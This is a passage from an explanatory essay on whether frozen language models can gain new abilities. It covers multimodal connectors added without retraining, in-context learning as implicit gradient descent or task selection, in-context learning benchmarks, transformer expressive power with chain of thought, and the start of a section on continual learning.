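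*Text-Only LLM Goes Multimodal*, an article on MILS, identifies the scorer as a multimodal embedding model, which measures how similar a text is to an image, a video or an audio clip. The language model writes the text and runs the search, but only the scorer processes the image, video or audio. MILS can therefore describe only differences that the scorer detects, and it cannot handle a new data type until someone has built a scorer for it.

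### Why a text model can use other data

Training on text may itself be part of the explanation. Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained mainly its input and output layers on images, protein sequences and puzzles involving strings of bits. They reported that it did about as well as transformers trained entirely on those tasks. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, tracing the result to badly chosen step sizes in training. They found that with better step sizes, training on text still helped with other data, but only when the whole model was trained further.

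*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) measured how well language models compress images and audio. A model that predicts the next piece of a file well can be used to compress it. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, reached 30.3%. These figures exclude the model itself, which is far larger than the files. The results still show that a text-trained network can pick up regularities in images and sound, though predicting the next byte of a recording is far easier than understanding what someone says in it.

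Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. As vision and language models improve, they argued, their representations increasingly place the same items close together. If the representations were similar enough, a simple calculation could connect any encoder to any language model without paired examples.

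Kielian and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found a sharp limit. They took Gemma 3 4B's vectors for the vocabulary entries it shares with Qwen3 4B, another company's model, and replaced them with Qwen's vectors, converted with one calculated matrix and a single length adjustment. The replaced entries made up most of the test text. Gemma's score on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell only from 78.7% to 77.5%, so the two models' word vectors are closely related.

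They then tried to move a trained speech connection from one language model to another with the same kind of matrix. They tested 113 variants fitted only to vocabulary or text, on 628,167 recordings in total, and at least half the words were wrong in every recording. When they trained the matrix on the speech connection's own output, the best pair of models had an error rate of 3.2%, the same as before the move. That matrix mostly failed with a connection from a different speech encoder, but a matrix trained on the output of both connections worked for both.

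This is probably because the speech vectors do not resemble word vectors. An ordinary token vector has a similarity of about 0.55 to 0.63 with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, while a speech vector has only 0.11 to 0.14. The relationship between two models' word vectors is therefore a poor guide to where speech vectors should go. The low similarity also means that the projector does more than turn speech into words for the language model to copy. The frozen layers can use vectors unlike any they would get from text, if training has found the right ones.

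This helps to reconcile the experiments on calculated projectors. Matching overall statistics puts the new vectors in a range the layers can handle. Gröger and colleagues then succeeded because a second stage of training taught the system what the vectors meant. Zhang and colleagues had only 20 examples in a prompt to teach this, and their results were above chance but weak.

### Who trained the encoder

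"Training-free" usually means that nobody takes a gradient step when the new data type is added. In each of these methods, some network had already learned about that type of data.

| Method | What had learned about the data beforehand | New gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| One-matrix speech connection (Kielian and colleagues) | A speech recogniser's encoder | The matrix and rescaling steps, on 960 hours of speech |
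| PathWeave (Yu and colleagues) | An encoder for each data type | Adapters for each data type |
| SEMI (İnce and colleagues) | An encoder for each data type | The projector, on as few as 32 examples |
| PORTAL (Gröger and colleagues) | An image encoder | None for the projector at first, then the whole system on 665,000 examples |
| In-Context Representation Learning (Zhang and colleagues) | An encoder for each data type | None |
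| SMILES text | The language model itself, from its training text | None |
| MILS (Ashutosh and colleagues) | A model that scores text against pictures or sounds | None |

The counts of examples also leave out this earlier learning. SEMI's satellite encoder, RemoteCLIP, is a vision-language model, so it had already learned to relate satellite pictures to text before SEMI used its 32 examples. İnce and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes enough raw data to train an encoder, which some data types may lack.

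Every data type added in these experiments already had a suitable encoder, scorer or text notation. *V-LynX* (2026) comes closest to an exception. It sends the new data through a video model's existing, frozen vision encoder and trains only small LoRA modules that switch on for the new type. This avoids building a separate encoder, but the data still has to suit a network designed for pictures.

A frozen language model can transcribe speech through one trained matrix, so the argument against self-extending AI is wrong that a new data type requires retraining the network. The argument is correct, however, that something has to learn the new data. For an entirely unfamiliar sensor, that would probably mean training an encoder on many raw recordings, then training a projector on fewer recordings paired with descriptions. People did this work in all the systems above, but a program can run both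 steps because they are gradient training.

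## What a model can learn from its context

Another claim in the argument against self-extending AI is that a trained network can't gain a new ability while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning seems to contradict this, because a model that fails at a task will often succeed once its prompt contains a few worked examples. But the examples might only elicit an ability the model already had.

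### How fixed weights can learn from examples

Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new number x, and the task is to predict the matching y. An ordinary training program could fit a line y = wx to the pairs. It would measure the squared error over the examples,

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and find how the error changes with w, which is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At a starting value of w = 0, this equals −Σ yᵢxᵢ. One gradient step of size η therefore gives

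w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the new x is

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The last expression is also an attention calculation, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. Researchers call it linear attention because, unlike standard attention, it doesn't convert the query-key products into shares that add up to 1.

If the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the step size η is 0.2, the gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. Attention gets the same answer without computing w. Multiplying the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2 gives 3 and 6, multiplying these by the values 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, and multiplying their sum by 0.2 gives 6. If the prompt contains (1, 5) and (2, 10) instead, the same layer predicts 15. Its weights are the same in both cases because they determine only the step size and how the layer forms queries, keys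 and values.

One step gives the exact slope here only because a step size of 0.2 happens to suit the inputs 1 and 2. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step size gives a slope of 4 instead of 2. Training can find a step size that works well on average, and further layers can reduce the remaining error.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a linear-attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, then checked whether training produces a layer that does. They trained a single layer on a stream of random regression problems, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples each. The learned weights matched those they had constructed by hand, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. Stacks of several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and adding feedforward layers let the network fit curves.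 *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best possible method for a single linear-attention layer.

Large language models are much further from this picture because they use standard attention, their examples are words spread over many tokens, and they learned from ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the derivation and warns against reading it as an explanation of what practical transformers do.

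A more general result doesn't depend on regression. Suppose attention passes a vector a to the feedforward layer when the context is absent, and a + δ when it is present. The feedforward layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix W. It would produce the same result from a alone if its matrix were

W + (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

The added term is the product of one column and one row, so it has the form of the smallest possible LoRA adapter. *Learning without training* (2025) derives this equivalence and notes that the stored weights never actually change. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token position, later layers and more realistic transformer blocks.

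A prompt can therefore make a frozen network behave, for one token, as if it had different weights. This equivalence is limited evidence of learning because it follows from algebra for any context, including one that contains nothing to learn, and the equivalent weight change generally differs from token to token.

### How examples can select a task the model already knows

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are also compatible with a different account. Suppose a model already knows two rules, doubling and adding one. The first pair fits both rules and the second fits only doubling, so the model predicts 6 for x = 3 without having learned anything new. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats in-context learning as this kind of inference over hidden concepts, which one can write as

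p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts the model has. Examples change how much probability each concept gets, but the concepts come from training.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found direct evidence for something like this inside language models. They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the internal vector at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples, replacing the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The saved vector contained no information about corn, but it made the model name corn's colour, as it would have done with the examples.

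Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks, including translating single words, finding antonyms and naming capitals, on open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. The single vector kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The vector could also override the examples. When the examples in a prompt showed "give the next letter" but the vector they inserted was for "capitalise", the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. Every task was simple and had a one-token answer, and they leave open whether one vector would be enough for harder tasks. Researchers have also tried to write such vectors permanently into a model's weights.

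In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) replaced the examples with two vectors trained for each task. Their method, STAVE, adds one vector to the tokens that introduce the answer and the other to the rest of the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They tested it on the same 18 tasks and averaged the results over five language models.

| Help given to the frozen model | Average accuracy |
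|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 1 example | 64.3% |
| 5 examples | 86.8% |
| 15 examples | 90.8% |
| STAVE's two vectors, no examples | 91.5% |

The jump from 12.5% to 90.8% may involve little new learning. When Ding and colleagues examined a model that answers questions about images, they found that the right first token often ranked first among the task's possible answers even before they added the vectors, though the model almost never produced it. The vector on the answer tokens made the model respond in the expected format, and the other vector helped it choose the right answer for each question. The researchers conclude that the two vectors "mainly elicit answers the model already holds". Gradient training produced the vectors, so STAVE is not in-context learning. But its scores are similar to those of in-context learning, which suggests that in these tasks, such as giving the English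 for "bonjour", the examples also mostly elicit what the model already knows.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in an earlier paper, *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* They separated three things that examples might improve: knowing which answers are allowed, using the right format, and telling right answers from wrong ones. The examples contributed little to the third.

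The same model can also both recognise a task and learn one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads (attention units that work in parallel within a layer) for recognition and learning. Without the recognition heads, the model no longer recognised the task, but it mostly still did without the learning heads, though it gave fewer right answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds four different circuits for in-context learning in small transformers, including one that recognises tasks. Evidence that a model recognised one task is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

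### Functions outside the training data

The two accounts differ when the rule is less familiar. With the pairs (1, 2.37) and (2, 4.74), the gradient step gives a slope of 2.37 and predicts 7.11 for x = 3. A model that only selects among rules it has already learned would need "multiply by 2.37" to be one of them to make the same prediction.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version of this test. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on prompts that each used a new random rule, which multiplied 20 input numbers by 20 hidden coefficients and added the results. They then gave the frozen network examples of rules it had not encountered. Always answering zero would give an error of about 1. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine 20 coefficients, and 0.0006 after 40.

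Memorisation cannot explain these results. The network was trained on 32 million rules, but answering with the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2. Another network, trained on only 10,000 rules, had an error about as low as the first network's, although its closest memorised rule would have given an error of about 0.5. Training had produced a general method for working out the coefficients of such rules from the examples in the prompt.

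The method worked only for the kind of rule the network had trained on. Garg and colleagues trained networks that learned decision trees or small neural networks from examples, but each network was trained for that purpose. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained a network of the same size on both straight lines and sine waves. It identified from the examples which kind it had been given and fitted both well. But when the examples came from a line and a wave added together, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range.

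More varied training can extend that range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, 2025) trained transformers on sets of linear functions that differed in diversity. With little diversity, the networks could learn only functions like those in their training. As diversity increased, they switched fairly abruptly to a solution that worked for all linear functions. The same happened in nonlinear regression.

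Training on combinations also seems to matter. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes a network trained on Sudoku-like puzzles that combine rules from a fixed pool. The context for each puzzle contains either two solved examples or a short symbolic statement of the rules. The two kinds worked equally well when the puzzle combined known rules in a new way. This network had been trained on many combinations, while the one Yadlowsky and colleagues tested had never been trained on the sum of a line and a wave.

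Training data can determine whether a network learns in context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which this ability developed when related examples appeared close together in the training data, and others in which it developed but then faded as training continued.

These small networks show that fixed weights can contain a learning method, and that the method's range depends on the network's training data. They reveal little about the range of a large language model, whose training text covers far more than lines and waves. Researchers need material absent from that text to measure the larger model's range.

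### Unfamiliar languages and invented rules

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, became an early test of learning from context because very little of it is online. In 2024, Google reported giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

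A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, so it was unclear which the model had used. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) compared prompts that contained the whole book, only its translated sentences, or only the rest. The translated sentences helped more than the explanations did, though not uniformly. In one passage, only the version with translated sentences came close to "coconut leaves", but it missed "one hundred", which the version with explanations got right.

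This finding weakens the claim that the model learned grammar by reading about it, but not the claim that it learned from its context, because the Kalamang words and sentence patterns came from the prompt either way. Copying patterns from examples is still a more limited skill than applying a stated rule. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) tests rule application separately by creating languages from enciphered Latin and French text and giving the model a grammar for them. It concludes that models need training on more diverse languages, and perhaps other kinds of fine-tuning, before they can learn from explanations in general.

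Gradient training can teach a model an invented language. In *ConlangBench* (2026), training on about a million tokens of translated text raised one model's score for translating English into Klingon from 7.9 to 56.5 out of 100.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from context on a wider range of material. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge the models were unlikely to have, such as the legal system of an imaginary country, a new programming language or the manual for an invented product. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these documents. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%.

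The comparison with and without the documents shows that the models learned something from them. The scores are low partly because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. In one case, the prompt contained the documentation for a drone delivery system, and the user demanded a function that would bypass its safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because no such function existed. But it left out the airspace request that the documentation required, and met two of the four criteria.

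Models did worse on tasks where they had to work out a rule from data than on tasks where they were given the rule. They solved about 12% of the tasks based on experimental data, observations or simulations, roughly six percentage points less than in the other categories. All ten models date from 2025 and are now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

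In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. The models played each game five or ten times with their weights fixed. Li and colleagues measured learning as the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few.

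The clearest comparison varied only what the prompt contained. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, improved by 0.3 points when the software deleted each round before the next began, and by 16.9 points when the full record of earlier rounds stayed in the prompt. Claude Opus 5 dropped by 5.1 points without the record and improved by 11.4 with it. The models could not have recalled the complete tasks from training, because Li and colleagues had invented the rules. They could still use general skills from training, such as changing one thing at a time and keeping track of the results.

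The best models learned about as well as the best human players, at least over a few rounds. Claude Opus 5.5, working in a program that let it keep files and run calculations, improved by 23.0 points, while the person with the highest peak score improved by 21.6. That person had a higher peak than the model (84.3 vs. 80.1), but the model had a higher average over all rounds (61.0 vs. 53.5). Some models learned a rule but couldn't plan with it. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to stay.

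Dou and colleagues distinguish the new knowledge that the context supplies from the reasoning that the model must already have to use it, and this distinction applies to both benchmarks. A model that can already reason about rules may need only the rules of a new game to be able to play it. This counts as a new ability under the elicitation test set out earlier, because that test allows a prompt to explain a task but not to teach its content. The argument against self-extending AI is therefore wrong to claim that a model can gain a new ability only through retraining. However, none of these experiments shows a model learning a skill from its prompt when the skill needs reasoning the model can't do.

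### Wording, number of examples and length

In-context learning is less reliable than these averages suggest. Ding and colleagues note that accuracy depends on which examples the prompt contains and on their order, even though neither changes the task. The way a document presents its knowledge may also matter. In CL-bench, the model Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points higher at applying legal provisions set out like a reference manual than at giving legal advice on complicated situations, although giving advice also requires more judgement. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), experiments on in-context learning often reach contradictory conclusions because small changes in their settings alter the results.

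More examples usually help, up to a point. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, gave four language models between zero and 100 examples of tasks from formal language theory, which deals with patterns in strings of symbols. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the differences between the models shrank. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, however, the image model Idefics2-8B answered 67.6% of questions correctly with 16 examples and only 53.8% with 32. The longer prompt had 3,717 tokens, far fewer than current models can take. The accuracy of another image model, LLaVA, fell from 68.6% with 8 examples to 62.6% with 32, although its captions didn't get worse over the same range. Both models are small and old, so the exact number of examples at which accuracy starts to fall matters less than the fact that extra examples can reduce it.

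Dou and colleagues also found that models solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate was over 20% lower on inputs above 120,000 tokens than on inputs of up to 15,000. Longer documents may contain harder material, but the errors suggest that the models also failed to use the information they were given. More than half of the failed answers ignored relevant parts of the context, about 60% or more misapplied them, and many did both.

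This decline matters for a system meant to keep extending itself, because each lesson kept in the prompt lengthens it and could make earlier lessons harder to use. A separate dispute is whether longer contexts and better notes can overcome this or whether lasting learning requires changing the weights.

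## What a network with fixed weights can compute

A network whose weights never change computes one fixed function of its input, but it doesn't follow that its set of abilities is fixed too. The argument against self-extending AI relies on that inference. A laptop's processor also has circuits that never change, yet it can run thousands of programs that did not exist when it was made.

### A fixed machine that runs any program

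The theory behind this dates from 1936, when Alan Turing described an abstract machine with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol. The symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state comes next. Some of these machines are universal. If the tape starts with a description of any other Turing machine and an input for it, a universal machine produces the same output as that machine would. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) starts from a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Its table has at most 30 entries, which never change, yet it can run any program an ordinary computer can run, given enough time and tape.

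Fixed weights do not logically imply fixed abilities, because a fixed mechanism can follow instructions that arrive as data. Not every fixed mechanism can do this; a thermostat, for example, cannot. A trained network would need to have learned to carry out instructions reliably over many steps. Even a universal machine needs someone or something to write its program, and the program may take far too long to run.

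### How much work fits into one pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass by comparing transformers with circuits built from threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1 (or, in another version, if fewer than a set number are). A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems these circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length, for instance as its square or cube. Sorting and multiplying whole numbers are both in TC⁰ (*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, 2025).

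Merrill and Sabharwal showed that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The limit arises because a longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but adds no layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical levels, so more exact arithmetic would not remove the limit. However, the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a given model may still solve a problem outside TC⁰ for every input up to some size.

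To illustrate the limit, suppose that Ann, Ben, Cai, Dee and Eve start in rooms 1 to 5 and then swap rooms in pairs. Where they end up depends on the order of the swaps, so counting the swaps is not enough to work it out. If Ann swaps with Ben and then Ben swaps with Cai, Ann ends up in room 2, Ben in 3 and Cai in 1. If Ben and Cai swap first, Ann ends up in room 3, Ben in 1 and Cai in 2.

A parallel method can combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few for the rounds required. Constant-depth shortcuts exist for four people, but nobody knows one for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that five matters because, with five or more objects, every problem in a class called NC¹ can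 be converted into this one. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of simple two-input gates whose depth grows like the logarithm of the input's length. A constant-depth shortcut for five people would therefore mean that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but this was still a conjecture in November 2026, according to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026).

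Experiments with small networks fit the theory. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), transformers needed more layers to track longer sequences of rearrangements. A recurrent network with one layer learned to handle sequences of any length, because it updates its state after every item. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that transformers answering immediately mostly got about 20% right on such a task, the same as guessing among five options.

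### What written steps add

The same network can avoid the limit by writing out the arrangement after each swap, a technique that researchers call chain of thought:

| After | Ann | Ben | Cai | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cai swap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Eve swap | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cai and Dee swap | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

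Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so the work per row stays small however many swaps there are. The written text stores the information that the recurrent network keeps in its state.

A later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), shows how much the number of steps matters. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens), the network gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the network can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. A finite automaton can track the rooms, because five people have only 120 possible arrangements. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

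The proofs that steps help assume a slightly idealised transformer. For example, it divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. A polynomial-time computation can also be impractical. If the number of steps grows with the square of the input's length, an input of 1,000 tokens may need a million steps, each a pass through the network.

Lee tested an open model with 27 billion weights on streams of events that each rearranged five items. After two events, the model gave the right arrangement in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 when it wrote intermediate steps. Without the steps, it typically repeated the latest event as its answer. The theorem can't explain this failure, since combining two rearrangements takes very little depth. More likely, the model had never learned to combine them in a single pass, so a network's abilities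 can fall far short of what its architecture allows.

### Programming a transformer through its prompt

The theorems on written steps allow a different transformer for each problem. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer of finite size and proved that, for every function a computer can compute, some prompt makes this transformer compute it for every input.

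The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. The transformer writes down each step of the program and uses attention to reconstruct the contents of the tapes from this record. The network can't have memorised the functions it computes, because there are infinitely many of them and its weights are finite. The prompt can't list the answers either, because a finite prompt has to work for infinitely many inputs. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes the transformer at most about t × log t written steps, up to a constant factor, so the number of steps grows only slightly faster than the Turing machine's.

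The proof assumes exact arithmetic, idealised attention and room for any number of written steps. Real context windows are limited, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A laptop's memory is finite too, so this limit matters less than the fact that Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand.

Lewandowski and colleagues avoided this assumption by testing Llama 4, an existing language model. They converted the universal machine with 15 states into an equivalent system of 1,857 rules, most of which turn a pair of symbols into one new symbol. Software outside the model holds a string of symbols and gives the model two at a time. The model outputs the symbols that the matching rule requires, and the software appends them to the string and moves along by one symbol. An automated search found a system prompt (standing instructions placed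 before the input) with which the model applied all 1,857 rules correctly. Because each output depends only on the prompt and two symbols, and the software always picks the most probable token, checking each rule once is enough to verify every computation the system could run. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had earlier reported the same result for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

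This proves that existing weights can support universal computation, but the model only has to reproduce a table of 1,857 entries. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from networks with random weights, after training only a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. They conclude that language training improves "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, rather than creating universality. On this view, a model that fails at a task has in principle not been given the right prompt, though in practice that prompt may be impossible to find or may specify a computation that takes years.

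### What a prompt cannot change

Researchers have also proved limits on prompting. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied prefixes, which are vectors that gradient training fits to a task and that software inserts before the input at every layer of a frozen model. A prefix can do everything an ordinary prompt can, and more. Suppose a token in the input gives three other tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If a prefix attracts half of the attention, these shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, but the first token still gets twice as much as the second. In symbols, if the prefix gets a share p, the layer's output changes from t to

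(1 − p)t + pv

where v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. A one-vector prefix can therefore push the layer's output in one fixed direction, but it can't make the layer compare the input's tokens in a new way. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

Petrov and colleagues trained a single-layer network to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with the best prefix they could train, its accuracy was 0%. They then trained a larger network on four tasks: sorting in ascending or descending order, and adding one or two to each digit. With a prefix to select the task, the network did any of the four almost perfectly. A prefix could also make it sort the digits and then add one, a combination absent from its training, with 93% accuracy. But its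 accuracy was 1% at replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred, which needed a skill the network lacked.

The proof applies to one attention layer at a time. A prefix changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so attention can change in later layers. Petrov and colleagues show that these later effects are nevertheless more restricted than those of fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly altered attention in large language models, with longer prefixes altering it more, and concludes that fixed attention is not the reason prefixes perform badly. Other limits don't depend on this dispute. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a set of two examples that no prompt of any length can make a given one-layer transformer reproduce. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*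 (2025), a network trained to predict tosses of coins with random biases could not be prompted to predict optimally when only two biases were possible.

These limits are compatible with Qiu and colleagues' proof that some transformer can run any program given in its prompt. Petrov and colleagues tested transformers that had learned a few narrow tasks and had no way to read a program. Those transformers also answered directly, whereas the proof relies on the transformer writing out intermediate steps. What a prompt can add to a fixed network therefore depends on how general a method of following instructions the network has learned.

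### Whether training finds the right weights

A network that has learned a general procedure should also succeed on problems longer than its training examples, which is called length generalisation. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised model of training with a fixed vocabulary and standard position codes. They could guarantee length generalisation only for problems in TC⁰, even when the network writes out intermediate steps. The extra power that these steps give in principle may therefore be hard to learn.

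One difficulty is finding the right place in a long record, such as the latest of many entries about the same room. Kraus and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to add "signpost" tokens, which give each position in the problem a unique label that the network can search for. The second is to record changes instead of values, so that the network can find the current value by counting. If a value starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the network can work out that the value is now 1 without finding the latest change. They proved that, with both remedies and an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length.

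Networks of 25 million weights, trained on rearrangements of five objects, failed without the remedies on sequences much longer than those in training. With signposts, they succeeded on sequences up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes extended this further. Prompts that used numbers as signposts also helped three existing language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, without further training.

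In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to training a universal machine. They invented a small programming language, MicroPy, that can express any computation, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to execute MicroPy programs step by step. The training programs were random, and their executions were at most 128 lines long. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on programs written by people for tasks such as multiplying binary numbers. The network predicted every token correctly on executions of up to 7,552 lines, about 60 times longer than any in training.

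This is strong evidence that gradient training can produce a network that runs programs it has never encountered. Two features made the task easier. Software outside the network deleted the steps of each finished calculation, keeping only the result, so the context stayed short. MicroPy also has few basic operations, and training covered all of them, which would be impossible for instructions in English. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) obtained perfect length generalisation on logical expressions with only 280 trainable weights, but they designed the network so that each pass simplifies one level of an expression.

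Ordinary training offers no such guarantee. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), networks trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 sometimes solved puzzles of sizes 8 to 10. Success depended much more on the puzzle's structure than on the network's size.

### Long procedures in practice

A language model can fail to complete a procedure even when it can perform each step, because small error rates compound. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 38% chance of completing 95 steps without an error, and almost no chance of completing 1,000. To have an even chance at 1,000 steps, it needs about 99.93% accuracy on each.

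*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) measured this decline on simple arithmetic procedures. Averaged across models, accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5, and models rarely recovered after a wrong answer. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) found a similar pattern in realistic work, where models had to follow manuals for medical coding and US federal sentencing. The models often made plausible individual decisions but failed to carry out the whole procedure correctly. According to *LEAD* (2026), the most effective remedy is to have the model handle each step in isolation, which helps more than shortening the context.

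The best recent reasoning models can still follow some very long procedures. Lee gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps among five people, and told them not to run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave everyone's final room correctly for all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon got four right, Grok 4.7 got one, and the other four models got none. Five documents are a small sample, but a model with a 50% chance of getting each one right would get all five right only 3% of the time.

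These successes required a lot of text. Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. The length grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps, as the theory of written steps would suggest. At that rate, a context window of a million tokens would fill up after about 36,000 swaps, unless software outside the model kept track of the rooms.

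## Updating the weights after deployment

Further training could store what a model learns from its prompt in its weights, where it would outlast the conversation and take up no room in the context window. Developers don't let models train during use mainly because a gradient step that teaches a network something new can damage its existing abilities. According to the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning*, attempts to update weights during use still usually cause this damage or allow only very small changes.

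### Forgetting in a network with two weights

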